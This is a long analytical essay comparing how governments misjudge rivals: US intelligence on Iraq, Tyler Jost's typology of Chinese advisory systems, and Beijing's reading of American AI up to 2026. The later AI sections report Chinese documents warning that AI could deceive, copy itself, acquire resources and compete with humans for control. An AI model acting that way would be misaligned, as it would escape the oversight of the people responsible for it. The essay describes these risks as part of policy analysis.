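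Political pressure probably did not create the belief that Iraq was armed. The best evidence for this is that intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, also suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, and Bush could not have put much pressure on them. American analysts had held similar suspicions under President Bill Clinton. Rovner's argument better explains why American agencies stopped sounding unsure. This mattered because Congress and the public might have weighed "Iraq may have kept some old shells" quite differently from "Iraq has chemical and biological weapons".

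### Dissent on the record

American agencies that disagreed could say so in the estimate itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote there that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons in earnest. The Energy Department recorded its dissent about the tubes, although it still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

Iraqis who disagreed with Saddam took larger risks and left fewer records. In 1990 the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, told him that Iraq would lose a war over Kuwait, and Saddam dismissed him. In 1994, when Saddam wanted to invade Kuwait again, some division commanders gently warned him that they could not fight the Americans. He reportedly considered imprisoning the most outspoken of them, but only told him not to read so much. Iraqis could disagree with Saddam, but they could not know beforehand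 whether he would scold them, dismiss them or have them killed.

The American dissents made little difference before the war. The public version of the estimate left out many of the qualifications and did not say which agencies disagreed about the tubes. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The invasion began 13 days later. Bush and his advisers discounted accurate information that was publicly available.

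Dissent and open debate mattered more afterwards. The Survey Group's report came out a month before the 2004 presidential election, and John Kerry, Bush's opponent, used it to accuse him of misleading the country, according to PBS (2004). Britain held its own Iraq Inquiry into the war. Investigators could identify the American experts who had doubted the tubes because those experts had put their doubts in writing.

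Saddam had also ordered studies of the lessons of the Gulf War after 1991, but his officers had to assume that invading Kuwait had been a sound decision. The Republican Guard's commander praised his forces for escaping with modest losses, and the army kept practising how to disperse and hide, which prepared it poorly for a ground invasion. The Robb-Silberman commission could not examine President Bush's use of the intelligence either, but its readers, unlike the Iraqi officers, could point out the omission in print without fear of arrest.

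### What one pair of governments can show

The comparison is evidence that free countries are not reliably well informed about their rivals. The American agencies had far more money than Saddam's, better technology and analysts who did not fear execution, and they still reported weapons that did not exist. The agencies did better on Iraq's ordinary military capabilities. American commanders had a fairly accurate picture of these before the war, but were often surprised by how the Iraqis used them.

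Both governments were wrong, but about different things, so their errors don't show that the two systems were equally bad. Saddam misjudged American intentions and the strength of his own army, while the Americans misjudged whether Iraq had hidden weapons, which Saddam deliberately kept ambiguous. It isn't obvious which was harder to judge correctly. Iraq is also an extreme case, because Saddam had spent decades killing or dismissing able subordinates, and other authoritarian governments need not be as badly informed.

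Both cases also come from a war, so the comparison leaves out governments that understood each other well enough to avoid war. The Iraqi evidence is available only because the regime fell and its enemies seized its files. If Saddam had survived, outsiders might have heard a few rumours about executed ministers and very little about the 70 vehicles.

The more limited conclusion is that a democracy is more likely to record disagreement and to discover its mistakes afterwards. This helps with the next estimate but may come too late for the current decision. The commission reported two years after the invasion. A government that attacked a rival's AI laboratory because of a mistaken estimate could not undo the attack once an inquiry found the mistake.

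Chinese analysts assessing an American company will be trying to judge a hidden programme abroad, as the American agencies were in 2002. If the company has been secretive, they may not believe its truthful statement that it has no AGI, and they may read new security rules as proof of a breakthrough. Xi could also publicly commit to the view that America is close to AGI, which would put the analysts under the kind of pressure that Rovner describes. It is not publicly known whether a Chinese agency that disagreed could include its objection in the assessment that Xi reads.

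## China's foreign crises and the advisory system under Xi Jinping

Saddam denied his army maps of Baghdad because he feared a coup more than an invasion. The political scientist Tyler Jost thinks leaders everywhere face a milder form of the same choice. In the introduction to *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), he reports that states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. Often somebody in the government knew better. The United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965 even though its own war games had repeatedly forecast that this would not make the North stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Jost examines why such knowledge reaches some leaders and not others, drawing much of his evidence from China.

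### A leader's choice of advisory system

Well-informed officials are useful to a leader but also dangerous to him. A foreign ministry that thinks a war is a mistake can tell the leader's rivals as well as the leader, and in some countries the army can overthrow him. Jost argues that leaders give up some good information in exchange for protection from their own officials. They do this mainly through rules about who attends which meetings and who reads whose reports.

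In an integrated system, the diplomats, the military and the intelligence services all advise the leader and can see each other's information. A general who promises a quick victory has to defend the promise in front of diplomats who may want to prove him wrong. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but not to the others, so nobody is well placed to catch its mistakes. In a fragmented system, the agencies are largely cut off from the leader, and they have little reason to gather much information because it is unlikely to affect his decision.

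| Type | Do reports reach the leader? | Do agencies check each other? | Typical error | Jost's Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes | Fewer errors | 1962 |
| Siloed | Yes | No | One agency's false claim goes unchallenged | 2001 |
| Fragmented | Seldom | No | The leader hears too little, or hears his own opinions | 1969, 1979 |

According to Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, officials in a siloed system shape information to suit their own organization, like the weapons ministry that wants a bigger budget. Officials in a fragmented system instead shape it to fit what the leader already believes, like the worker in Prendergast's yes-man model.

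In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking* (2025), Jost said that in the fragmented case, officials try to find out what the boss thinks and then look for evidence that confirms it. If they can't do either, they write something bland enough to keep them safe whatever happens. Such a report gives the leader no information, even though it is neither inflated nor deflated.

People enjoy hearing that they are right and rarely discount agreement as much as they should. A leader who has cut himself off from his officials therefore grows more confident when they agree with him, even though he ought to know that he can't trust the little they send him. Jost accepts that in theory such a leader could ignore his officials and be no worse off than if he had decided alone.

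Jost thinks that a leader's choice of system depends on whether he fears his officials and on what he needs to stay in office. If he doesn't believe that they would harm him, he chooses an integrated system, because it gives him the best advice. If he fears them and is preoccupied with domestic politics, he can ignore foreign policy experts and choose fragmentation. If he fears them but faces serious threats abroad, he needs some of what the experts know, so he settles for silos.

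Democratic leaders make the same calculation. Lyndon Johnson, who became US president in 1963, cared most about civil rights and social programmes and feared that officials would leak against him. He moved the important Vietnam discussions from the National Security Council to a small Tuesday lunch, which left out much of the government. State Department officials who doubted that escalation would work had little influence on the decision.

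### The evidence from 152 countries

To test the theory, Jost classified the advisory systems of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. His main finding is that states with integrated systems were significantly less likely than others to start crises in which they failed to achieve their core objectives. He also found that nearly two in five leaders changed their system from one type to another, most of them after years in office. A classification of China's system in 2013, when Xi became president, may therefore not describe it today.

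The main finding is limited because leaders choose their advisory systems, and those who choose integrated ones may differ in other ways that help them succeed. Mastro (2025) notes in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, that allies of the United States are more likely to have integrated systems in Jost's data. Those countries might do better in a crisis because their opponents fear the United States. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it.

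The test also covers only crises that a state started. A leader who receives a good warning and does nothing, as Stalin did in June 1941, would not appear as a failure in this kind of data. So the finding is evidence that integrated systems prevent rash confrontations, but we can only assume that they also help leaders notice threats.

Jost examined China's international security crises from 1949 to 2012 and concluded that its advisory systems help explain most of its miscalculations. One country has too few crises to provide strong statistical evidence, so this conclusion depends on the individual cases.

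### Mao in 1962 and 1969

Jost's best example of a well-informed Chinese leader is Mao in 1962. That spring Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, thought the failure of the Great Leap Forward had given him a last chance to retake the mainland. Chinese intelligence noticed the preparations, and Mao consulted the Politburo, the military and the Foreign Ministry. The diplomats suspected Chiang was acting without American support. China and the United States had no formal relations, but their ambassadors could talk in Warsaw, so Chinese officials asked there. The Americans replied with a clear message, personally approved by Kennedy, that Washington was not behind an attack.

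The cable from Warsaw went to Mao, senior Politburo members, the intelligence service and the military, so they all had the same facts. China mobilized troops openly as a warning and did not attack. Wang Bingnan, the ambassador who received the message, wrote in his memoir that it had a big impact on Mao's thinking.

No Chinese official was to blame for Chiang's plans, so the case supports the idea that officials can report foreign news to leaders more easily than domestic news. It also shows that a reassuring report can prevent a war, provided the leader trusts the people who bring it.

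By 1969 Mao had broken most of this system. He feared that the party would lose its revolutionary zeal after his death, so in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party and government that wrecked the foreign policy agencies. Relations with the Soviet Union had also turned hostile. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Mao came to believe that China might be next and that striking first would make Moscow back off.

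In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet troops on a disputed stretch of the northeastern border. The Soviet Union escalated there, opened a second front in the west by August, and was making veiled nuclear threats by autumn. Historians disagree about how serious those threats were, but the Chinese leadership took them seriously. According to Jost, Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign that an attack on China was coming, so Mao provoked the threat he had feared by ordering the ambush.

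Chinese diplomats had quietly questioned how severe the Soviet threat was and thought there were alternatives to fighting. Jost argues that these doubts had no real influence on Mao because the advisory system had been wrecked. Some historians think Mao wanted a foreign crisis to unite the country after years of upheaval. If so, better advice about Soviet intentions might not have stopped the ambush, though it might have made him more careful afterward.

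### Deng and Vietnam, 1979

China's last major war began in February 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, wanted to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia and moving closer to the Soviet Union. He had in mind China's 1962 war with India, when a short campaign had shown the Chinese army's strength and India had changed its policy.

The Chinese army took its objectives in Vietnam, but it advanced slowly and lost many men. The Cultural Revolution had damaged it far more than Deng had assumed when he planned the war. The war displayed Chinese weakness instead of strength, and Vietnamese documents record officials saying that Vietnam had taught China a lesson.

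Officers knew the army's condition but were afraid to describe it in formal meetings. Deng got most of his good information through private conversations, and he seems to have grasped the problem only around January, after he had committed to the invasion. Nobody appears to have asked how Vietnam would react if the army performed badly.

Another possible explanation is that Deng, during his struggle with Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, wanted a war that the bureaucracy disliked so that he could show it who was in charge. Or he may have wanted to expose the army's weaknesses so that he could reform it. Jost replies that the main evidence for the army-reform explanation is a speech from the end of the war that sounds like an excuse. He also doubts that a leader who wanted to look strong would have tied himself so closely to planning a war that might go badly.

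Jost's account has a gap, though. Deng also misjudged the American reaction, and the advisory system can't be blamed for that, because he heard the warning in person. When he visited Washington in late January, President Jimmy Carter discouraged the invasion and suggested that China could move troops to the border instead.

### The aircraft collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3, a slow, propeller-driven reconnaissance aircraft, off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and China held them for 11 days while it demanded an apology.

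*China after Mao*, a chapter of Jost's book, contrasts the 2001 collision with the 1979 war with Vietnam. Before the war, officials were afraid to tell Deng what they knew, so his information was incomplete. In 2001 the leaders did receive reports, but these were inaccurate, and other agencies were discouraged from contesting them. China's official account was that the American plane had suddenly turned into the fighter. The military had the most to lose from any other explanation, because its pilots had been flying very close to American planes. Washington had complained about this only months earlier, so evidence outside the military should have made officials suspicious.

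China and the United States settled the dispute when Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death. The case is a weaker test of Jost's theory than the other two, because the crisis began with an aircraft collision that no leader had ordered. But it is closer to the present system. It happened under a collective leadership, no purge was under way, and the officials involved had little reason to fear for their lives.

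### What the officials did not know either

Mastro, who studies Chinese security policy at Stanford, thinks these cases make the information look too clear. Jost looks for something the bureaucracy knew and the leader didn't, but officials also work from incomplete evidence and disagree about what it means. In 1969, for example, Chinese diplomats doubted that the Soviet Union would attack, but they had not seen the Soviet records that Jost can cite. Another official could reasonably have pointed to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia as evidence that it might, and Mao would still have had to guess after hearing both.

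Mastro also notes that a leader can misjudge a crisis even when his agencies have done everything right. She cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give great weight to vivid, personal impressions of an adversary, while intelligence agencies concentrate on what they are trained to measure, such as weapons, so the two can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A crisis also leaves little time, and it is unclear which advisory system delivers a useful answer fastest.

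An integrated system has the limits these criticisms identify, but it keeps its main advantage. Under one, Mao and Deng would still have been uncertain about Moscow and Hanoi, but someone would have had a chance to argue with them.

### What Xi has changed

Xi has given central party bodies more control over policy. In 2018 he turned several "leading small groups", which coordinated ministries, into permanent commissions, including one for foreign affairs.

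Jost doubts that the Central National Security Commission has ended the isolation of the security agencies. He told ChinaTalk that the commission was essentially a new name for an older group with much the same members. It may have more staff, but according to public reporting it has concentrated on domestic security. He sees the most important division as the one between the civilian agencies and the military, which reports through the separate Central Military Commission. Xi has tightened his personal control of that body but not connected its lower levels to the civilian agencies. The generals can therefore still send him information that no diplomat or civilian intelligence officer has checked, much as they did in 2001.

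Xi has also removed many of the people who advise him. In 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, and the defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost their posts within months of their appointment. By January 2026 Xi had dismissed or placed under investigation five of the six generals who joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022. They included Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, who was one of the few senior officers with combat experience, having fought in the border conflict with Vietnam.

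It is hard to judge how the military dismissals have affected the information Xi receives. The official reasons for most of them are corruption and breaches of party discipline. Investigators who discover that a general has been lying about equipment give Xi a more accurate picture. But he had promoted these men himself, so if the charges are true, he had been misinformed about them for years. Their successors know how easily a general can fall and may be reluctant to tell him that the army isn't ready.

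Chinese experts also have to be more careful with foreigners. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, widened the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security, without specifying which ones. Academics at state institutions commonly need permission to travel abroad. In December 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's real growth in recent years might have averaged about 2%, less than half the official rate. American newspapers reported that the authorities then barred him from speaking in public. Experts who avoid foreign travel to stay out of trouble will know less about America, and changing the rules for reporting to Xi would not make up for that.

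*Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a similar system, with highly centralized decisions, divided intelligence channels and a reluctance to pass bad news upward. It also warns of groupthink and bureaucratic rivalry on the American side.

### Tong Zhao's echo chamber

Advisers who sincerely share a leader's mistaken beliefs can mislead him without deliberately distorting their reports. Tong Zhao, the Carnegie Endowment researcher who explained why Hu Wei had published his essay online, made this argument in "How China's Echo Chamber Threatens Taiwan" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). He argued that Xi, China's policy experts and the Chinese public reinforce one another's beliefs about Taiwan and the United States.

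Xi says that China must unify with Taiwan and demands loyalty from officials and scholars. Experts then compete to suggest how to do it, and few question whether hurrying is wise. Censors remove posts that question using force but leave up violent patriotic ones, so Xi can mistake the absence of dissent for support. State media describe America as a mortal threat, and experts add theories that Washington wants a war over Taiwan to weaken China. A frightened public then expects Xi to be tough, which makes it harder for him to back down. Even diplomats, who might once have urged caution, now use confrontational language.

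This would weaken the remedy Jost recommends. Integrated systems work because diplomats and generals see the world differently and argue. If both are convinced that America wants a war, having them advise Xi together will mostly make him more certain of it.

Zhao relies mainly on private conversations with Chinese experts and his own reading of the public debate. He reports, for example, that many senior advisers say in private that China must achieve unification even if it means war with the United States. Outsiders can't check this, and those advisers may be as careful with him as they are with their superiors. He also notes that Xi's refusal to renounce force received the loudest applause of his speech at the 2022 party congress, but delegates have strong reasons to applaud whether or not they agree.

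In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026), 87.5% of Chinese respondents thought the United States aimed to contain China's development. This shows that the belief is common, but not that propaganda caused it. The belief may also be correct, since Washington has restricted what China can buy. About 80% of respondents viewed American citizens neutrally or positively, so hostility toward the United States has limits.

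The weakest part of Zhao's argument is the claim that public opinion is limiting Xi's choices. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, many Chinese internet users called for a strong response and were disappointed by what the government did. Zhao treats this as evidence of public pressure on Xi, but it also suggests that he could resist that pressure.

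### Tariffs and the end of zero-COVID

Xi may be better informed than all this suggests, because he can compare reports from many channels. China has also judged some foreign questions well. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 125% on China and expected it to give in. China retaliated with tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. Scobell and He write that Beijing rightly assumed that a trade war would hurt America at least as much and expected Washington to back down eventually. The two governments agreed to a truce in May and another after Trump and Xi met in October.

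This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the advice that China could withstand the tariffs was both correct and welcome. Xi could have heard it from an honest economist or a flatterer.

The end of the zero-COVID policy is a better test, because advice to end it was unwelcome. Xi had closely associated himself with the policy, which used mass testing and lockdowns to stop every outbreak. By 2022 the Omicron variant was spreading too fast for these measures to work, and a lockdown in Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people for about two months. In May the Politburo Standing Committee nevertheless told officials to struggle against any words or actions that questioned the policy. The government relaxed some rules on 11 November. Later that month, protests broke out in several cities after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi. Many people blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. On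 7 December the government abandoned most of the remaining controls.

Those who think Xi listens to evidence can point out that he reversed his signature zero-COVID policy within a month. The relaxation also began before the protests, so somebody had probably already persuaded him that the costs were too high. Sceptics reply that the costs had been obvious since the spring, and that by December the virus was out of control anyway. The government had also prepared badly. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and outside estimates of deaths that winter range from around one million to nearly two million.

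The sceptics have the better argument about timing. Xi probably didn't need a secret report to know that Shanghai was locked down, so the delay may have come more from stubbornness than ignorance. The lack of preparation looks more like a failure of advice. An official who drew up a plan in the summer of 2022 for the end of zero-COVID would have had to explain why he thought the policy would end.

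### Which type fits today

Of Jost's three types, the siloed one best fits Xi's advisory system. Jost told ChinaTalk that he was "reasonably convinced" that Xi had inherited a siloed system. The military still seems to be separate from the civilian agencies, and information clearly reaches Xi from many directions. Jost's theory also predicts silos for a leader who distrusts his officials but is deeply concerned about a foreign rival.

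It is much less certain that the system has stayed this way. The dismissals and Xi's personal control may be pushing it towards fragmentation, in which officials mostly repeat what he thinks. But outsiders could see the Cultural Revolution destroy Mao's system, and nothing comparable has happened to the formal structure since 2012. Jost warns that most signs of fear come from junior officials, and that nobody outside knows whether fear also affects the people who speak to Xi directly. Jost relied on a detailed record of Mao's meetings that the party published decades after Mao's death, and researchers may have to wait as long for a record of Xi's.

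In a siloed system, the analyst in Beijing could write an accurate report on an American laboratory and still fail to convince Xi. The military might send him a more alarming assessment, based on worse information, through its own commission. She would not know that it existed, and Xi would have to choose between the two reports himself.

Jost suggests that if officials will not pass on good information, foreign governments may be able to correct a Chinese leader's mistaken beliefs only by talking to him directly. This is sensible advice, but Deng invaded Vietnam less than three weeks after Carter tried this approach with him.

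## Beijing's reading of American AI, 2016 to 2026

No internal Chinese assessment of American AI is public, so outsiders have to work from what the party has published over ten years, such as plans, regulations, summaries of leaders' meetings and articles in party journals.

A plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, commits money and sets officials' priorities, so it is a fair guide to what leaders want. An article in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, shows what its editors think is safe to print, which may differ from what leaders believe. Scientists sometimes express views before they appear in either source. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws on the work of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, to argue that experts' public commentary helps inspire and shape that policy. A scientist's warning in a party newspaper may therefore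 be an early sign of what officials will think, or only the scientist's own opinion.

### From a Go match to "general AI"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. An estimated 280 million people in China watched, according to Plain Sight, an unsigned blog that credits the match with prompting China's national AI programme. The blog is weak evidence for that claim, but the timing fits, since the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan sixteen months later, in July 2017.

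The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a CSET study, points to another goal in the plan, a "first mover advantage". It interprets this as a gap that keeps widening, because AI may help to build better versions of itself. If the planners meant this, they had something like an intelligence explosion in mind in 2017. But that interpretation is the study's, and "first mover advantage" is an ordinary phrase in Chinese industrial policy.

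The plan also listed research on *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". It is unclear whether this means AGI. Hannas and Chang told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that Chinese documents use the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeably, often with the English letters in brackets. Their 2022 study was more careful, equating the term with a broad search for more capable AI, which might equal human intelligence, exceed it or fall short of it. A Chinese official who uses the term could mean a machine that does any intellectual job or a chatbot that is good at many things.

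The plan is good evidence that the leadership wanted to beat the United States in AI, but it offers little evidence of how fast they thought American AI was advancing.

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy, and the official summary told officials to take the development of general AI seriously, encourage innovation and guard against risks. Politburo summaries are short and carefully drafted, so even this one clause shows that ChatGPT had got the attention of the country's top two dozen leaders within months. But by "general AI" the leaders may have meant large chatbots rather than AGI, and the clause contains no judgment about American companies.

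### AGI or adoption

In August 2025 the State Council published guidelines for "AI+", a policy of using AI throughout the economy, from factories to public services. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one.

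The guidelines revived an argument about whether Beijing takes AGI seriously. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published that autumn, argues that it does. The government backed a Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. In 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering several branches of AGI. That same month Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage in AI. According to the paper, China is pursuing frontier research and wide adoption together because each supports the other.

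Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same Politburo session. State television's headline about the session stressed an "application-oriented" approach. In 2023 some delegates to the annual session of China's legislature had called for a crash programme to build AGI, but a year later most of them considered it a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, and proposals for basic research on it tended to be sidelined. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes discussion in Beijing as less abstract than in Washington and centred on economic and industrial uses.

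The adoption side has the better evidence about central policy up to 2025. Jamestown quotes the Chinese originals at length, but almost none of its quotations from Xi or from the "AI+" guidelines contains the term for AGI, and it acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term in 2018. It also treats an industry ministry order about "general large models" as proof that AGI had entered industrial policy, but the phrase describes models like those behind ChatGPT. A "general AI" contest that it cites from Inner Mongolia was for applications, and was held alongside the launch of a centre for bringing AI into industry. Local governments offered subsidies, and calling a project "general AI" probably helped to get one. Jamestown also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, although the 2017 plan it has just quoted contains the Chinese term.

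Still, Beijing's emphasis on adopting AI does not prove that it is indifferent to AGI. Two ministries backed the Beijing institute, and a government that badly wanted AGI might prefer to talk about AI's uses in factories.

The dispute is about what China wants to build, which is only indirect evidence of what its leaders expect the Americans to build. According to Rinehart, the policy researcher Harry Krejsa said at a Washington event in 2025 that if he were Xi and listened to what American laboratories said about transforming the economy, he would find their lead "nearly intolerable". Krejsa asked why the situation had not already become more dangerous. The simplest answer is that Xi did not believe the laboratories. Alternatively, he may have believed them but seen nothing useful to do beyond what China was already doing. If the simple answer is right, his prior for American AGI was low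 in 2025, and an analyst who wanted to agree with him would have lowered the estimates in her reports.

### Warnings in print, 2026

The party press became more willing to discuss extreme risks in 2026. In January the *People's Daily* printed a dialogue with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Watching Super AI"). The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), appeared in February with "Better slow than sorry" as the rest of its headline. At a forum in Beijing in July, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report from the news site Guancha (观察者网). His appearances show that editors could publish such a view, but not that any official shared it.

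The party press also published the opposite view. Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box but a tool. He warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to "strategic misjudgment" (战略误判). He also acknowledged that China still depended on foreigners for high-end training chips, that it had grown used to following others, and that most of the central theoretical advances had come from the West. An official journal will evidently print that China is behind, at least when the author also explains how it will catch up.

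The government's actions that spring are better evidence than the articles. Anthropic had released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software automatically. Mint (2026), in a story from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. By early July regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's own most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. So officials heard quickly about one American capability and believed it, which was easy because anyone can check a security flaw that a machine has found.

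In July Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted in September that loss of control was appearing more often in official speeches and documents. Some of that increase may reflect new conviction, but officials could safely repeat the concern once Xi had raised it. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how many officials had noticed the danger before he spoke.

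### Chen Yixin and the regulator

The clearest official statements came in mid-September, while Americans were arguing over warnings that AI could end humanity within years. On 13 September, state media published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He listed threats to party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military.

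The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* adds that Chen named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make software flaws easier to find and weaponize. His ministry was clearly following particular American models. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*) that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks.

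This is the nearest thing to a public report of what Beijing says in private, but nobody can check it, and the official belonged to an administration divided over whether to negotiate with China, in which anyone who favoured talks had a reason to describe Beijing as worried. Accounts also differ on what worried Chen. The *Los Angeles Times* describes his subject as runaway AI, but *The Korea Times* reports that he feared what "hostile forces" might do with the technology, such as flooding the country with faked videos. VandeHei quotes him on "cognitive warfare against China". A security chief can believe all of that without believing that an American company is near AGI. If the official was right, the article is good evidence of alarm about today's models in foreign hands.

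On 14 September the cyberspace regulator published the 2026 version of its AI safety framework. The 2025 version had already warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The new one added that AI was increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive. Regulators usually clear such passages with other agencies before putting them in an annual document, so this one probably reflects a view that several parts of the government could accept. However, the framework covers AI in general. The loss of control it describes could begin with Chinese or American systems, and it does not estimate when that might happen.

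China's AI rules suggest that officials think the danger is some way off. Companies must label AI-generated content and get official approval before they release a model, but no law requires them to test whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to 聯合新聞網's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量*, a Taiwanese summary of a *New York Times* report.

### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

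On 16 November *Qiushi* published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects reactions to it. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others read it as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy. The warning did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 to mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

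The journal's grave warning may also have had a diplomatic purpose. Three days after it appeared, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The journal may have been preparing party members for an agreement. Even then, the warning would be some evidence that the leadership thought the danger was real, since leaders who thought the Americans had made it up would have less reason to prepare anyone.

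The article makes it safer for officials to write about rapid self-improvement in their own reports, because they can now cite *Qiushi*. It probably reduces the risk more than any other published text. It doesn't show whether Xi believes an American company could set off rapid self-improvement in 2027 or 2040.

### Who gains if American progress looks small

Low estimates of American progress suit officials who have promised that China will catch up. They also suit anyone who has built a career on the slogan that the East is rising and the West is declining, which party officials have repeated since about 2021.

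Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that monitors AI models. The institute had found that the best models now succeeded one another within weeks instead of months. In *Qiushi* in May, Yu (2026) concluded that leading Chinese teams could often match or overtake foreign rivals on key technologies within one or two such cycles, which would make the gap a matter of weeks. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a joint survey by *Qiushi* editors and another research institute, put China in the "first tier" of global AI. Both institutes come under the industry ministry, which is accountable for the performance of Chinese industry.

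Yu's data could as easily have supported a frightening article. If new models arrive several times faster than they did two years ago, a rival who gets slightly ahead may be able to stay ahead, and Yu himself says that AI is moving from passive training towards "self-evolution". He chose the comforting conclusion, but because he reported the acceleration, an attentive reader could still draw the frightening one. Stalin could have done much the same with Golikov's report of March 1941.

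Low estimates of American AGI progress can also rest on a sound observation about something else, such as the wider economy. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarizes an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that enormous American spending on AI has not raised productivity much outside the technology industry. He may be right, but a laboratory could build AGI before any American factory or hospital changed how it works, so productivity figures would be one of the last indicators to reflect it.

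Yang Jianlei's article contains a more technical version of the same temptation. He hopes that China can escape what he calls the West's "brute-force" habit of piling up computing power and electricity. An analyst who shares that hope will tend to see new American data centres as wasteful. If computing power turns out to matter most, she will have misread the best public indicator of American progress.

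### Who gains if it looks large

Laboratories and agencies that want money gain from overstating American progress, because a foreign threat is a respectable argument for funding. State funding for AI is large. RAND counts an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidized computing and state-backed laboratories in several cities, and describes some of the spending as wasteful.

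In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, published a plan in *Qiushi* for a "high-speed rail" network to connect China's computing centres. According to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, he called computing power a matter of national security and described similar efforts in the United States, Europe and Japan. His laboratory specializes in networks. He may be right that China needs this one, and there is no sign that he exaggerated the foreign programmes, but a minister reading the article would learn about them from someone promoting his own plan.

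A laboratory that wants a grant can't exaggerate the American lead too much, though, because leaders who think the Americans have almost won have an obvious reason to spend the money on something else. The most profitable claim is that the Americans are slightly ahead and that China could overtake them with proper support. This exaggerates both the urgency and what Chinese laboratories can do, so a leader who believed it would think the race was closer than it is.

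The security services gain from danger of any kind. Chen's ministry protects the country from hostile foreigners, so it has reason to stress what they could do with AI. On 26 November, Fu Xiaoqiang, president of a research institute linked to the ministry, published a front-page article in the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he urged leaders to prepare for the worst cases and proposed a national network, run with AI, that would combine information from different state bodies to detect threats. The network might help a siloed system by putting several agencies' information in one place. But it would also be a permanent system for finding threats, much as Operation RYAN was in Moscow, and his institute's patrons would be natural candidates to run it.

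However, security officials mostly exaggerate different things from scientists. Chen warned about misuse, infiltration and lost control of information, all of which his officers could act on immediately. A counter-intelligence service can do less about a forecast that an American company will have AGI in 2028.

### Warnings that sound like containment

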